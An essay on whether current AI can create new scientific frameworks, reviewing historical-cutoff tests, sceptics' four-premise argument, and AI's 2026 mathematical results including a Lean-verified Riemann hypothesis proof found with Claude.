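Researchers have begun to build models of the kind this test needs. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter language model on English text from before 1931. They suggest checking whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, like the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation. Their first model is too weak for a failure to mean much. Given examples of computer programs, it could write correct new ones only if they were one simple line or a small change to an example.

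Part of the weakness comes from the historical text. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. They estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Tests whose training text stops in 1904 or 1911 would have less. A fair test of today's most capable systems would therefore require a way to train an equally capable one on much less text.

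Later knowledge also gets into the training data despite filtering. The talkie model's data included information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany, probably from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check for such leaks using questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff reveal a leak, but wrong answers are reassuring only if the model can answer questions about earlier events. A model could also pass this check even if its training data included a later physics textbook.

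Another approach is to test a modern model on disguised discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, so that a model would have to work out the solution instead of recalling it. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much recognition can matter. Researchers gave a language model with 20 billion parameters pairs of explanations and asked it which one reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did, and which one patched the old theory, as Lorentz's did. It chose correctly in 87 percent of trials when the episodes had their real names and in 48 percent when they had neutral names, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

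Relativity was the exception, at 100 percent in every condition, because the model could identify it from its characteristic formula. The failures show that success on famous cases is poor evidence that the model can recognise a new framework. They do not prove that it cannot, because removing the names also removes what a physicist would know about the quantities involved. The experiment also covers only five episodes and one fairly small model.

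In all these tests, whoever sets the problem already knows that a breakthrough exists and roughly where it lies, which makes the task easier. Einstein had to decide for himself that gravity was worth rethinking. A test of whether a system can find new questions would have to let the system choose what to work on.

### Why nobody can judge at the time

Tests on future discoveries would avoid leaks and hindsight, but judges would have to recognise a valuable new idea. Novelty alone is a low standard. Boden reports that in the early 1980s a computer program designed a three-dimensional chip that won a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to experts. Novelty can also be hard to establish, because an obscure paper may describe an equivalent idea under another name. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists mostly ignored them until several reached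 similar results in 1900.

Usefulness takes even longer to establish, because it depends on what other people do later. Scientists sharpened blurred images from the Hubble Space Telescope with existing algorithms, and doctors later used the same algorithms in early screening for disease. Researchers who count breakthrough patents have to wait years to identify one, because they need to compare it with later patents.

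Novelty and usefulness don't reliably go together either. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which Lee Fleming found that inventions using unfamiliar components and combinations were less useful on average, but that their usefulness varied more, with more failures and more chances of a breakthrough. In a 2015 study, Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili found that patents that started new topics tended to come from searches in familiar areas, while economic value was associated with novelty and broader recombination. A measure that rewards distant combinations would therefore miss some of the ideas that open new fields.

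Experts can also be wrong about new frameworks, because they judge them by the standards of the old ones. Boden's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. The RAND commentary, written before AI's mathematical results of 2026, predicted years of dispute in which some experts would call an AI system's ideas groundbreaking and others would call them obvious. Mathematicians can avoid much of this dispute over new results by testing AI on open problems that they already consider important. They can't test for good new questions in the same way, because nobody can list in advance the questions that no one has thought to ask.

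## The argument that current AI cannot produce the ideas that matter

Many scientists accept that AI can solve hard problems but doubt that it can change how people understand the world. For growth, this doubt matters only as part of a longer argument with four premises:

1. Transformative change depends on ideas that break with existing frameworks.
2. Current AI systems cannot produce such ideas.
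3. More scale and more training of the same kind will not change this.
4. People who use AI will not supply the ideas fast enough.

The conclusion is that transformative change, again meaning progress about ten times as fast, requires a different kind of AI. Few authors defend all four premises, and some who defend one of them reject another.

### Whether transformative change needs new frameworks

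Thomas Wolf made an influential version of the argument in *The Einstein AI model* (2025), a reply to Amodei's forecast of a compressed century. Wolf estimates that science has one or two paradigm shifts a year, that these make up the "lion's share" of a century's progress, and that the rest is mostly noise. Amodei also thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, but he expects AI to make them.

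In an Asimov Press essay on disruptive science, the neuroscientist Alvin Djajadikerta explains why better predictions may not replace new concepts. For centuries, breeders recorded which animals they mated and what the offspring looked like. An AI system trained on those records could have predicted the size or yield of the next generation, and farmers would have valued those predictions. But it would not have discovered the gene or DNA, so nobody could have developed gene therapy. Nobody would have noticed its absence either, because nobody would have imagined it.

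The main objection is that much economic growth has come from recombining existing ideas, as with the shipping container, and from small improvements. Chip density grew 35 percent a year, which compounds to more than 160,000-fold over 40 years, mostly through better engineering of a device whose basic physics was already known. New frameworks also need ordinary research before they are worth much. A largely sympathetic reply to Wolf, published by O'Reilly, questions whether anyone would care about Einstein if astronomers had not measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse.

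A defender can reply that chips depend on quantum mechanics, which was once a new framework. That is true, but an economy can keep advancing on old frameworks for a long time. Radio broadcasting, for example, began about half a century after Maxwell's equations. How long existing frameworks last depends partly on AI. If they still allow 50 years of improvements at today's pace, AI that makes those improvements ten times as fast would exhaust them in five. Nobody knows how many improvements are left, so the first premise could be wrong for the next few decades but right for the century as a whole.

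For the argument to work, both premises must also use the same standard for how big a break an idea has to make. Wolf counts the use of CRISPR for gene editing as a paradigm shift, although Boden might call it a combination of a known bacterial mechanism and a new purpose. If ideas like this count, the first premise is quite plausible but the second is hard to defend, because AI is good at connecting things. If only ideas like relativity count, the second premise is stronger but the first is weaker, since relativity did little for incomes.

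### Trained to answer, not to doubt

Wolf supports the second premise by pointing to what developers reward. They train models to give good answers and measure progress with tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose very difficult questions all have known answers. Copernicus, by contrast, rejected what the textbooks and experts of his time taught. In Wolf's terms, he went against his whole training set. Wolf therefore expects current methods to produce "yes-men on servers" that fill gaps between things people already know.

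Djajadikerta fears that such systems will lead to "hypernormal science", in which researchers get better at making predictions within current theories but lose the ability to ask new kinds of questions. His example is William Farr, who found that London's 1849 cholera outbreak killed more people in low-lying areas. Farr blamed bad air that collected in low places, but the real cause was contaminated water from the Thames. An AI trained on his records could have predicted which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it could not have come up with the idea of a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind.

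This is a good objection to AI that learns only from a fixed table of data, but it is weaker against a system that can request new data. In 1854, the London doctor John Snow compared households supplied by different water companies and showed that the water was spreading cholera, without identifying the microbe. A modern language model could at least suggest such a comparison.

*Creativity in Machine Learning*, a white paper from Mihaela van der Schaar's lab at the University of Cambridge, applies Boden's categories to AI. It says current models can recombine ideas and explore the solutions to a defined problem, but are likely to struggle with transformational creativity, which here means revising the problem itself. The lab attributes this difficulty to how developers train AI. Its second white paper, *From Phenomena to Problems*, explains that supervised learning starts from fixed labels,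 reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) starts from a fixed reward, and even AI agents usually treat their task as given.

However, a fixed goal does not necessarily determine the concepts that a system uses to reach it. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet people went on to develop the concepts of physics. The group's claim is also weaker than the second premise. The group argues that transformational creativity does not emerge naturally from current training, and proposes ways to encourage it.

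People also learn from existing text, so learning from old ideas does not by itself rule out producing new ones. Darwin, for example, borrowed from Thomas Malthus's economics and Charles Lyell's geology. ARIA, a British government research agency, has looked for a way to test whether AI is more limited than people in producing new ideas from old ones. Its June 2026 post (ARIA, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invent hidden rules and fictitious instruments, and a model has to design experiments to discover the rules. Because the rules are made up, the model cannot simply remember them.

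*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can give up a familiar answer. It uses mathematical problems that have a usual answer, but adds conditions that rule it out and leave only one correct structure. Several models dropped the usual answer and found the right one, which is evidence against the simplest version of Wolf's claim, that training ties models to what they have seen. But the researchers supplied the conditions that made the usual answer wrong, whereas Copernicus had to find his own reasons for doubt. Models seem less inclined to doubt without such a prompt. In a large test with working scientists, described in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), no model proposed on its own that an expected effect might not exist.

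### Whether machines can form new explanations

The most detailed defence of the second premise comes from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, which a wet street can illustrate:

- **Deduction** applies a rule. Rain wets streets and it is raining, so the street is wet.
- **Induction** finds a rule. The street has been wet after every rainfall, so rain wets streets.
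- **Abduction** guesses an explanation. The street is unexpectedly wet, so perhaps it rained, or perhaps a pipe burst.

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produced general relativity. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist drops seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, as they do under gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent and built his theory on that principle.

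The data gave Einstein almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit differed from Newton's prediction by only 43 arcseconds per century, roughly one part in 12 million of the angle the planet travelled in that time. A system rewarded only for more accurate predictions would have gained almost nothing by switching theories. Zahavy thinks Einstein relied instead on an imagined physical experience, which language models lack. He suggests giving AI "world models", simulated environments in which it can act, so that it could cut an elevator's cable and see what happens.

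Zahavy concedes that a model might notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations, much as it finds a bug in a program. This weakens his point about prediction errors, because people can ask AI to look for contradictions as well as to predict data. His remaining objection concerns the step from seeing the contradiction to choosing new assumptions. He limits his proposal about simulated physical experience to the physical sciences.

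Other researchers doubt that this step requires a body or a simulated one. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. He did this without imagining any sensation, using mathematics from Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the arrangements of atoms. They also cite an example from a reply to Zahavy: Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations mostly by deduction from special relativity and quantum theory. But Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to reach, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, when Einstein completed them.

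Balani and Panda believe that neither data nor deduction could have led Planck to his idea, but new data played a part. Measurements in Berlin in 1900 had contradicted the accepted formula for radiation. Planck first found a formula that fitted them, then looked for assumptions that would explain it. Current AI could plausibly do the first step, and the second seems more like searching through borrowed methods than inventing something from nothing.

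Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, describes an AI model that looked at a diagram from research on the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed, and then verified, that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. As Farmer says, one such case can refute a claim that AI can never form a scientific hypothesis without a body, but it doesn't show how often or how reliably AI can do so. The model's hypothesis also joins two existing structures, which is closer to recombination than to a new framework.

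The sociologist Harry Collins gives another reason why science needs people. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that scientific intelligence belongs to groups, whose members agree on what to look for, what counts as a result and what to call it. In the 1980s, a program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but people had already cleaned its data to fit those laws. Much of the judgement that science requires may never appear in print. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper, relying on unwritten knowledge they had built up mainly in conversation.

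This is a serious problem for a model that learns only from publications. It may not apply to AI agents that work with a laboratory for months and have access to its meetings and messages, but those agents would have to keep learning from what they hear, which current models do poorly. Collins himself answers "Not yet" to the question of whether machines can mimic human intelligence.

Laboratory evidence has already made the strongest version of Zahavy's claim controversial. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a paper about scientific judgement, notes that experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by systems such as Google's Co-Scientist. It emphasises the human judgement still needed to understand, check and take responsibility for AI's claims, even if a machine produces the explanation.

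### Learning by trial

The best reason to think AI can go beyond its training data is that it can be trained by trial and error, with a checker evaluating its attempts. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, describes discovery as three steps: produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. He says pure generative AI does the first step but cannot tell which of its new ideas are good. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he considers systems that do all three steps "capable of true creativity and true discovery".

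DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and within a day it played better than any human. Its style was highly original, and it could not have copied that style from human games because it was not trained on any. Programming and mathematics work in a similar way when a computer can run the program or check the proof. Sutton's list of creative systems includes the programming agent Claude Code, so he supports the second premise only if "current systems" means models that do not test what they produce.

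Wolf replies that a brilliant move in Go still solves a problem set by the rules of Go, and that an achievement like Einstein's would be to invent a game as good as Go. Djajadikerta makes a similar point about chess, which has simple rules but complicated winning strategies. In science, the winning theory may be very simple, as special relativity is, but there is no rule for deciding which theory has won. In 1905, for example, experiments could not distinguish Einstein's theory from Lorentz's.

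Developers could try to reward simplicity. A program called AI Feynman looks for the simplest equation that fits the data. It recovered all 100 equations in a test based on Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. But it had clean data with the right variables already chosen. Simplicity is also unreliable on its own. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons embedded in it was simple and matched what physicists knew at the time, but it was wrong.

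Experiments provide a more reliable check, but they are slow. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a physicist who has helped to train AI, makes this point in response to November's headlines about AI and the Riemann hypothesis. A proof settles a question in mathematics, but a consistent theory of gravity may not describe our universe. Human theorists face the same limit, so it explains why new frameworks take time to establish but doesn't show that AI could never propose one.

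### Does the criterion keep shifting?

A common complaint about the sceptics is that they set a new test every time AI passes the old one. A columnist for El País (2026) makes this complaint with mock sympathy for the robots, listing chess, Go, poker, protein shapes and the Turing test as achievements that stopped counting once AI managed them, and rediscovering relativity as the latest test. According to a Greek article republished by NewsNowGR, Elon Musk objected that rediscovering relativity is a standard for superintelligence, since Einstein was exceptional even among people.

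The complaint that sceptics keep moving the target is fair when the question is whether machines are intelligent, but it is less relevant to growth. If transformative change depended on new frameworks, victories at chess and poker would not bring it closer, however unfairly people had judged them. Not every sceptic has moved the target, either. Wolf wrote in 2025 that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and that he would not count it as a paradigm shift. He set a harder criterion for mathematics in advance, which was to connect unrelated fields in a way that opens up a new area of research.

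Some of his other statements have held up less well. He wrote that models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, but Farmer's example contradicts this. He repeated the comparison with inventing Go in remarks reported by Fortune (2025), before AI's major results of 2026.

By late 2026, most sceptics accepted that AI was good at solving problems and mainly doubted its ability to choose or frame them. The physicist John Sous of Yale, for example, told The News International (2026) in October that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. In November, Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, but that another physicist, Suvrat Raju, thinks current models lack the "scientific taste" to pick a question worth studying.

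| Sceptic | What AI can do, in their view | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf (2025) | Will soon find exceptionally elegant proofs | Asking questions nobody has dared to ask |
| Zahavy (January 2026) | Could derive general relativity from its assumptions | Inventing the assumptions |
| Sutton (2026) | Make discoveries when it can test its output | Learning continually from experience |
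| Collins (September 2026) | Make discoveries in closed domains, even some that people cannot | Helping a community invent new language |
| Sous (October 2026) | Solve any well-defined problem | Modelling something confusing |

Hassabis, who proposed the relativity test, said in May 2026 that current systems "clearly can't" pass it, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*. But a few years without an AI Einstein is weaker evidence than it seems, and cannot settle whether AI can produce a paradigm shift. If Wolf is right that there are one or two such shifts a year, and up to 10 million people do research, the average researcher would need 5 to 10 million years to produce one. An AI workforce equal to a million average researchers would produce one every 5 to 10 years. Some people are far more likely than others to make such discoveries, so AI might produce them faster or never produce one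 at all.

### More training of the same kind

The third premise is a forecast about AI research. In *AI Is Great at "Normal Science," but Breakthroughs Still Belong to People*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Keith McCormick, a visiting professor at the University of Virginia, divides experts into those who expect larger versions of current models to reach general intelligence and those who think this needs a scientific breakthrough. McCormick belongs to the second group. Leading AI developers also disagree. In *Introductory Notes*, Manyika (2026) contrasts Amodei, who expects scaled-up models to learn the causes of biological processes from enough data, with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who says scaling is bringing diminishing returns and AI needs a new paradigm.

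Balani and Panda make the strongest claim, that the problem will persist at any scale. They argue that scientists abandon a theory when the consequences of keeping it become too serious, while being wrong has no consequences for a language model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training). They cite an experiment in which models' accuracy fell from 100 to 17 percent as the tasks got harder, while the spread of their possible answers hardly changed. This suggests that the models did not detect when a task was beyond their ability. It doesn't show that a larger system must have the same weakness, especially if a checker rejects its failed attempts and makes it try again.

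The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "the same kind" of training. Around 2024, AI companies began to train language models extensively by trial and error as well as on text. A sceptic could call this the new ingredient that scaling needed, while an optimist could call it an improvement to the same networks. Wolf's main request, rewarding models for questioning what they know, might require only another change like this.

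### People working with AI

Even if machines never produce a new framework, they could give people more time to do so. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, told the New York Times that AI's suggestions let him do five experiments instead of 50 (republished in The Star as *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?*). Manyika describes a similar prediction by DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, who expects the scientist to become less a solver of puzzles and more an "architect of questions". Djajadikerta, who otherwise defends much of the argument, thinks people and AI working together may be the fastest way to find the analogies behind new paradigms.

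Suppose AI could perfectly do everything except create new frameworks. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, the largest possible gain would then depend on how much of today's research spending goes to creating frameworks, and on whether the money saved elsewhere can pay for more of that work.

| Share of spending on new frameworks | Highest gain if savings fund more of that work | Highest gain if they cannot |
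|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 32% | 10 times | 3 times |

Nobody has measured this share, but Kuhn and Boden both thought scientists spend most of their time working within existing frameworks. If framework-breaking work makes up less than 10 percent of research, people could do all of it and progress could still speed up tenfold. These figures are upper limits, because real AI is not perfect and experiments take time. The middle column also assumes that more funding buys proportionally more deep ideas. If only a few people have the necessary talent, the right-hand column is more realistic.

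The best defence of the fourth premise is that AI may also use up people's time or steer them away from unusual questions. Sky News Arabia describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper within hours, but people needed weeks to check it. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers in which research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that major AI breakthroughs may concentrate computer scientists on the winning approach. Research could become narrower on average and still produce more breakthroughs if enough people used their freed time to explore, but the narrowing suggests that they won't do so automatically, so funders and universities would have to reward exploration.

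### If only one premise fails

All four premises are partly about facts, but the first three also depend on definitions that people need to agree on before looking at the evidence.

| Premise | What needs defining | Evidence that could settle it | What follows if only this premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change needs new frameworks | How big a break counts | How much past growth came from each kind of idea, and how much existing frameworks still offer | AI could transform the economy with existing frameworks, though new ones might matter later |
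| 2. Current AI can't produce them | Whether "current AI" includes checkers, tools and laboratories | A useful new framework from AI on a problem it chose itself | Change need not wait for a different kind of AI |
| 3. More of the same won't help | What counts as the same kind of training | Results of successive models on one fixed test | Change waits for larger or better-trained versions of current AI |
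| 4. People with AI are too slow | Little, once "fast enough" means a tenfold gain | How often people who use AI open up new fields | People remain essential, but change can still come |

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false, so it is less certain than each premise looks on its own. If the premises are independent, someone who is 80 percent sure of each should be only 41 percent sure that all four are true. At 90 percent each, the figure is 66 percent.

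Even if this argument is wrong, that would not prove that rapid change is coming. Slow experiments, physical work and the time companies take to adopt new technology could still hold progress back, however good AI's ideas are. The argument also doesn't establish when a different kind of AI might arrive. If it took 50 years, much of the century's growth would come from causes other than today's AI. If researchers built it within five years, perhaps with the help of current AI, all four premises could be true and still make little difference to incomes in 2100.

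## What AI's results in mathematics show about new ideas

Between May and November 2026, AI solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. These problems are a good test of whether AI can produce new ideas, because mathematicians had said beforehand what they thought the hardest problems would take. In March, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" a solution requires either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The first would be a new framework and the second a recombination. A correct proof could contain either, so mathematicians have to examine the proof to see which it contains.

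### A disproof with borrowed tools

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a flat surface. A square grid gives many such pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with little human help beyond the first prompt. According to ScienceAlert, it found patterns with many more such pairs for infinitely many values of n. But even a version improved by the mathematician Will Sawin reportedly beats the grid only when n reaches about 10^2,000,000.

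The model used tools from algebraic number theory, whereas people had mostly approached the problem through geometry and combinatorics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, said he would have recommended the result to a leading journal without hesitation. He also said that many of the ideas were already in the literature and that an expert would have needed at most a hint to look them up, so by his account the disproof recombined existing ideas.

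Most mathematicians had thought Erdős was probably right, so the result counts against Thomas Wolf's fear that training turns models into yes-men. But an older model apparently had to be prompted to disagree. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how the mathematician Xiao Ma got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to find the same disproof. He mainly told it that a disproof already existed and that it should think of some profound ideas and develop one. The older model could evidently do the mathematics once it was told which answer to look for. The essay adds that OpenAI had probably searched through many Erdős problems before it solved one, in which case a single success is little evidence of how often AI has such ideas.

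### Two problems from physics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed according to these equations. In September, an OpenAI model solved it in 88 hours, as the Hindustan Times (2026) reported. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on a rival proof. On 20 November, they published a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed without any outside force.

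Both are new results on a question that mathematicians considered important, but it is less clear whether they needed new concepts. The two teams reached similar results within months of each other, perhaps because the necessary ideas were already available, or perhaps because both teams gained access to powerful AI at about the same time.

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had long used such theories successfully without a proof that this one makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that it does on 26 October. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", concerns the minimum energy of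 the theory's particles and was still open in late November. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but complained, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof rests on. Their complaint also suggests that people had already supplied some of the important ideas.

### 372 problems in one day

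On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. The counts below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

| | Number | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI posed to its model | about 4,000 | – |
| Problems with published results | 372 | 100% |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% |
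| With a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% |
| Proofs that needed repairs by 10 October | 14 | 4% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 1% |

The Hindustan Times gives a lower count of 127 problems with Lean proofs, or about a third. An average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

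The model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it attempted. OpenAI did not list the problems the model failed to solve, which would be very useful evidence about new ideas. If the failures were mostly problems that experts expected to need new concepts, the sceptics' view would look stronger. If they were spread evenly, the need for new concepts would not seem to be what stops AI. The low share of counterexamples is also informative, because a search can sometimes find one by chance. Most of the results are general proofs, which have to cover every possible case.

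The most famous of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. The AI proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" rules them out in an eighth of the strip's width on each side.

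This limits how far the number of primes below x can be from its predicted value. The new limit is roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would give roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, these are about 10^14 and 10^8, ignoring smaller factors, so the full hypothesis would give a limit about a million times tighter.

This proof is a very strong example of recombination. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked it and found many of its ideas familiar. The paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of various primes. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things "that people had toyed with" but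 had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

Another of the 372 results departs further from what experts expected. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. The AI proof does without such a formula. Dropping the assumption that a proof would need one is a small example of what Margaret Boden considers the mark of transformational creativity, but the concepts in the problem stayed the same.

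The quasi-Riemann proof also depends on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers in the release cite it. AI is therefore already recombining its own results, as inventors do in Martin Weitzman's growth model. AI has produced a similar series of results in theoretical computer science. In November, for example, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved a 2009 conjecture about quantum computing by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis.

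### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Anthropic's AI model Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the centre line to 67.2 percent, after trying 650 ideas that failed. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that even an optimist could see no way to get from these approaches to the Riemann hypothesis itself. He may have been right about them, but a different approach worked within three months.

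On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof after four checks:

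1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the logic. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

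#### Who did what

Alpöge chose the approach. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he set out to combine two ideas from a much simpler "toy" setting and found the right place to apply them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

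His main example builds on work by Sergei Stepanov, who found a new way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each point. A polynomial of degree 100, for example, has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If each point is a zero repeated ten times, the curve has at most ten points.

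Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The ideas from the toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to imitate one with a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make his fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

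The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov determinants, so another company's AI may have supplied part of the inspiration. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University told the New York Times that he thought Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert can do with AI than of what AI can do alone. The unit distance result is clearer evidence of what AI can do alone, though its ideas were less ambitious.

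### What mathematicians have found inside the proof

When Keating first saw the Riemann proof, he thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard was more cautious, telling the Hindustan Times that it was too early to know how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough in theory building and how much used existing techniques. Theory building means creating concepts and frameworks that explain why results hold and suggest what to ask next. Negative numbers are a simple example, because nobody could subtract three from two before someone developed them.

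The proof's original length is a poor guide to how much new theory it contains. The final argument makes up only 6.6 percent of the code, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories not yet in Lean's library. Alpöge later admitted that he was joking when he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the new version proves the same results and has passed independent checks. Volunteers had earlier tried deleting unused code from the original, but this shortened it by only about 8 percent. The much larger reduction came from reorganising the argument, which is a modest sign that AI can help improve a theory as well as prove results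 with it.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes it as a surprising link between the primes and three established subjects (elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions). A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number from zero to a million that is divisible by 2^20 (1,048,576) must be zero. The argument applies this kind of reasoning to far more complicated objects to limit how unevenly the primes can be spread.

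*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about sums over primes and two well-understood transformations that turn this estimate into the hypothesis. The difficulty appears to be concentrated in the estimate, where the proof uses the chain of theta lifts. If the proof contains a new concept, it is probably there.

The evidence so far favours Tao's second possibility, a new connection between areas. Most of the named ingredients are old, and the clearest novelty is in how they are combined. But Alpöge calls one of the ideas from the toy setting new and shocking, and mathematicians have not yet worked through the whole estimate, so it could still contain the beginnings of a new theory.

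### New mathematics, or more from the old?

If the proof contains a new theory and Claude contributed much of it, then current AI can produce at least some of the ideas that sceptics said it could not. If existing mathematics was enough, the sceptics may still be right about AI's limits, but experts overestimated how often hard problems need new frameworks. Either outcome weakens the argument that AI cannot transform a field without a new kind of system.

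I would put more weight on the second outcome.

On present evidence it is the more likely one, and it would also explain why the problem went unsolved for 167 years. Maynard says the proof seems to use "an awful lot of mathematics". If solving the problem required more fields than any one person could master, the obstacle was the burden of knowledge, which AI is well placed to relieve. Other problems that seem to need a new framework may likewise be solvable by someone who knows enough fields at once.

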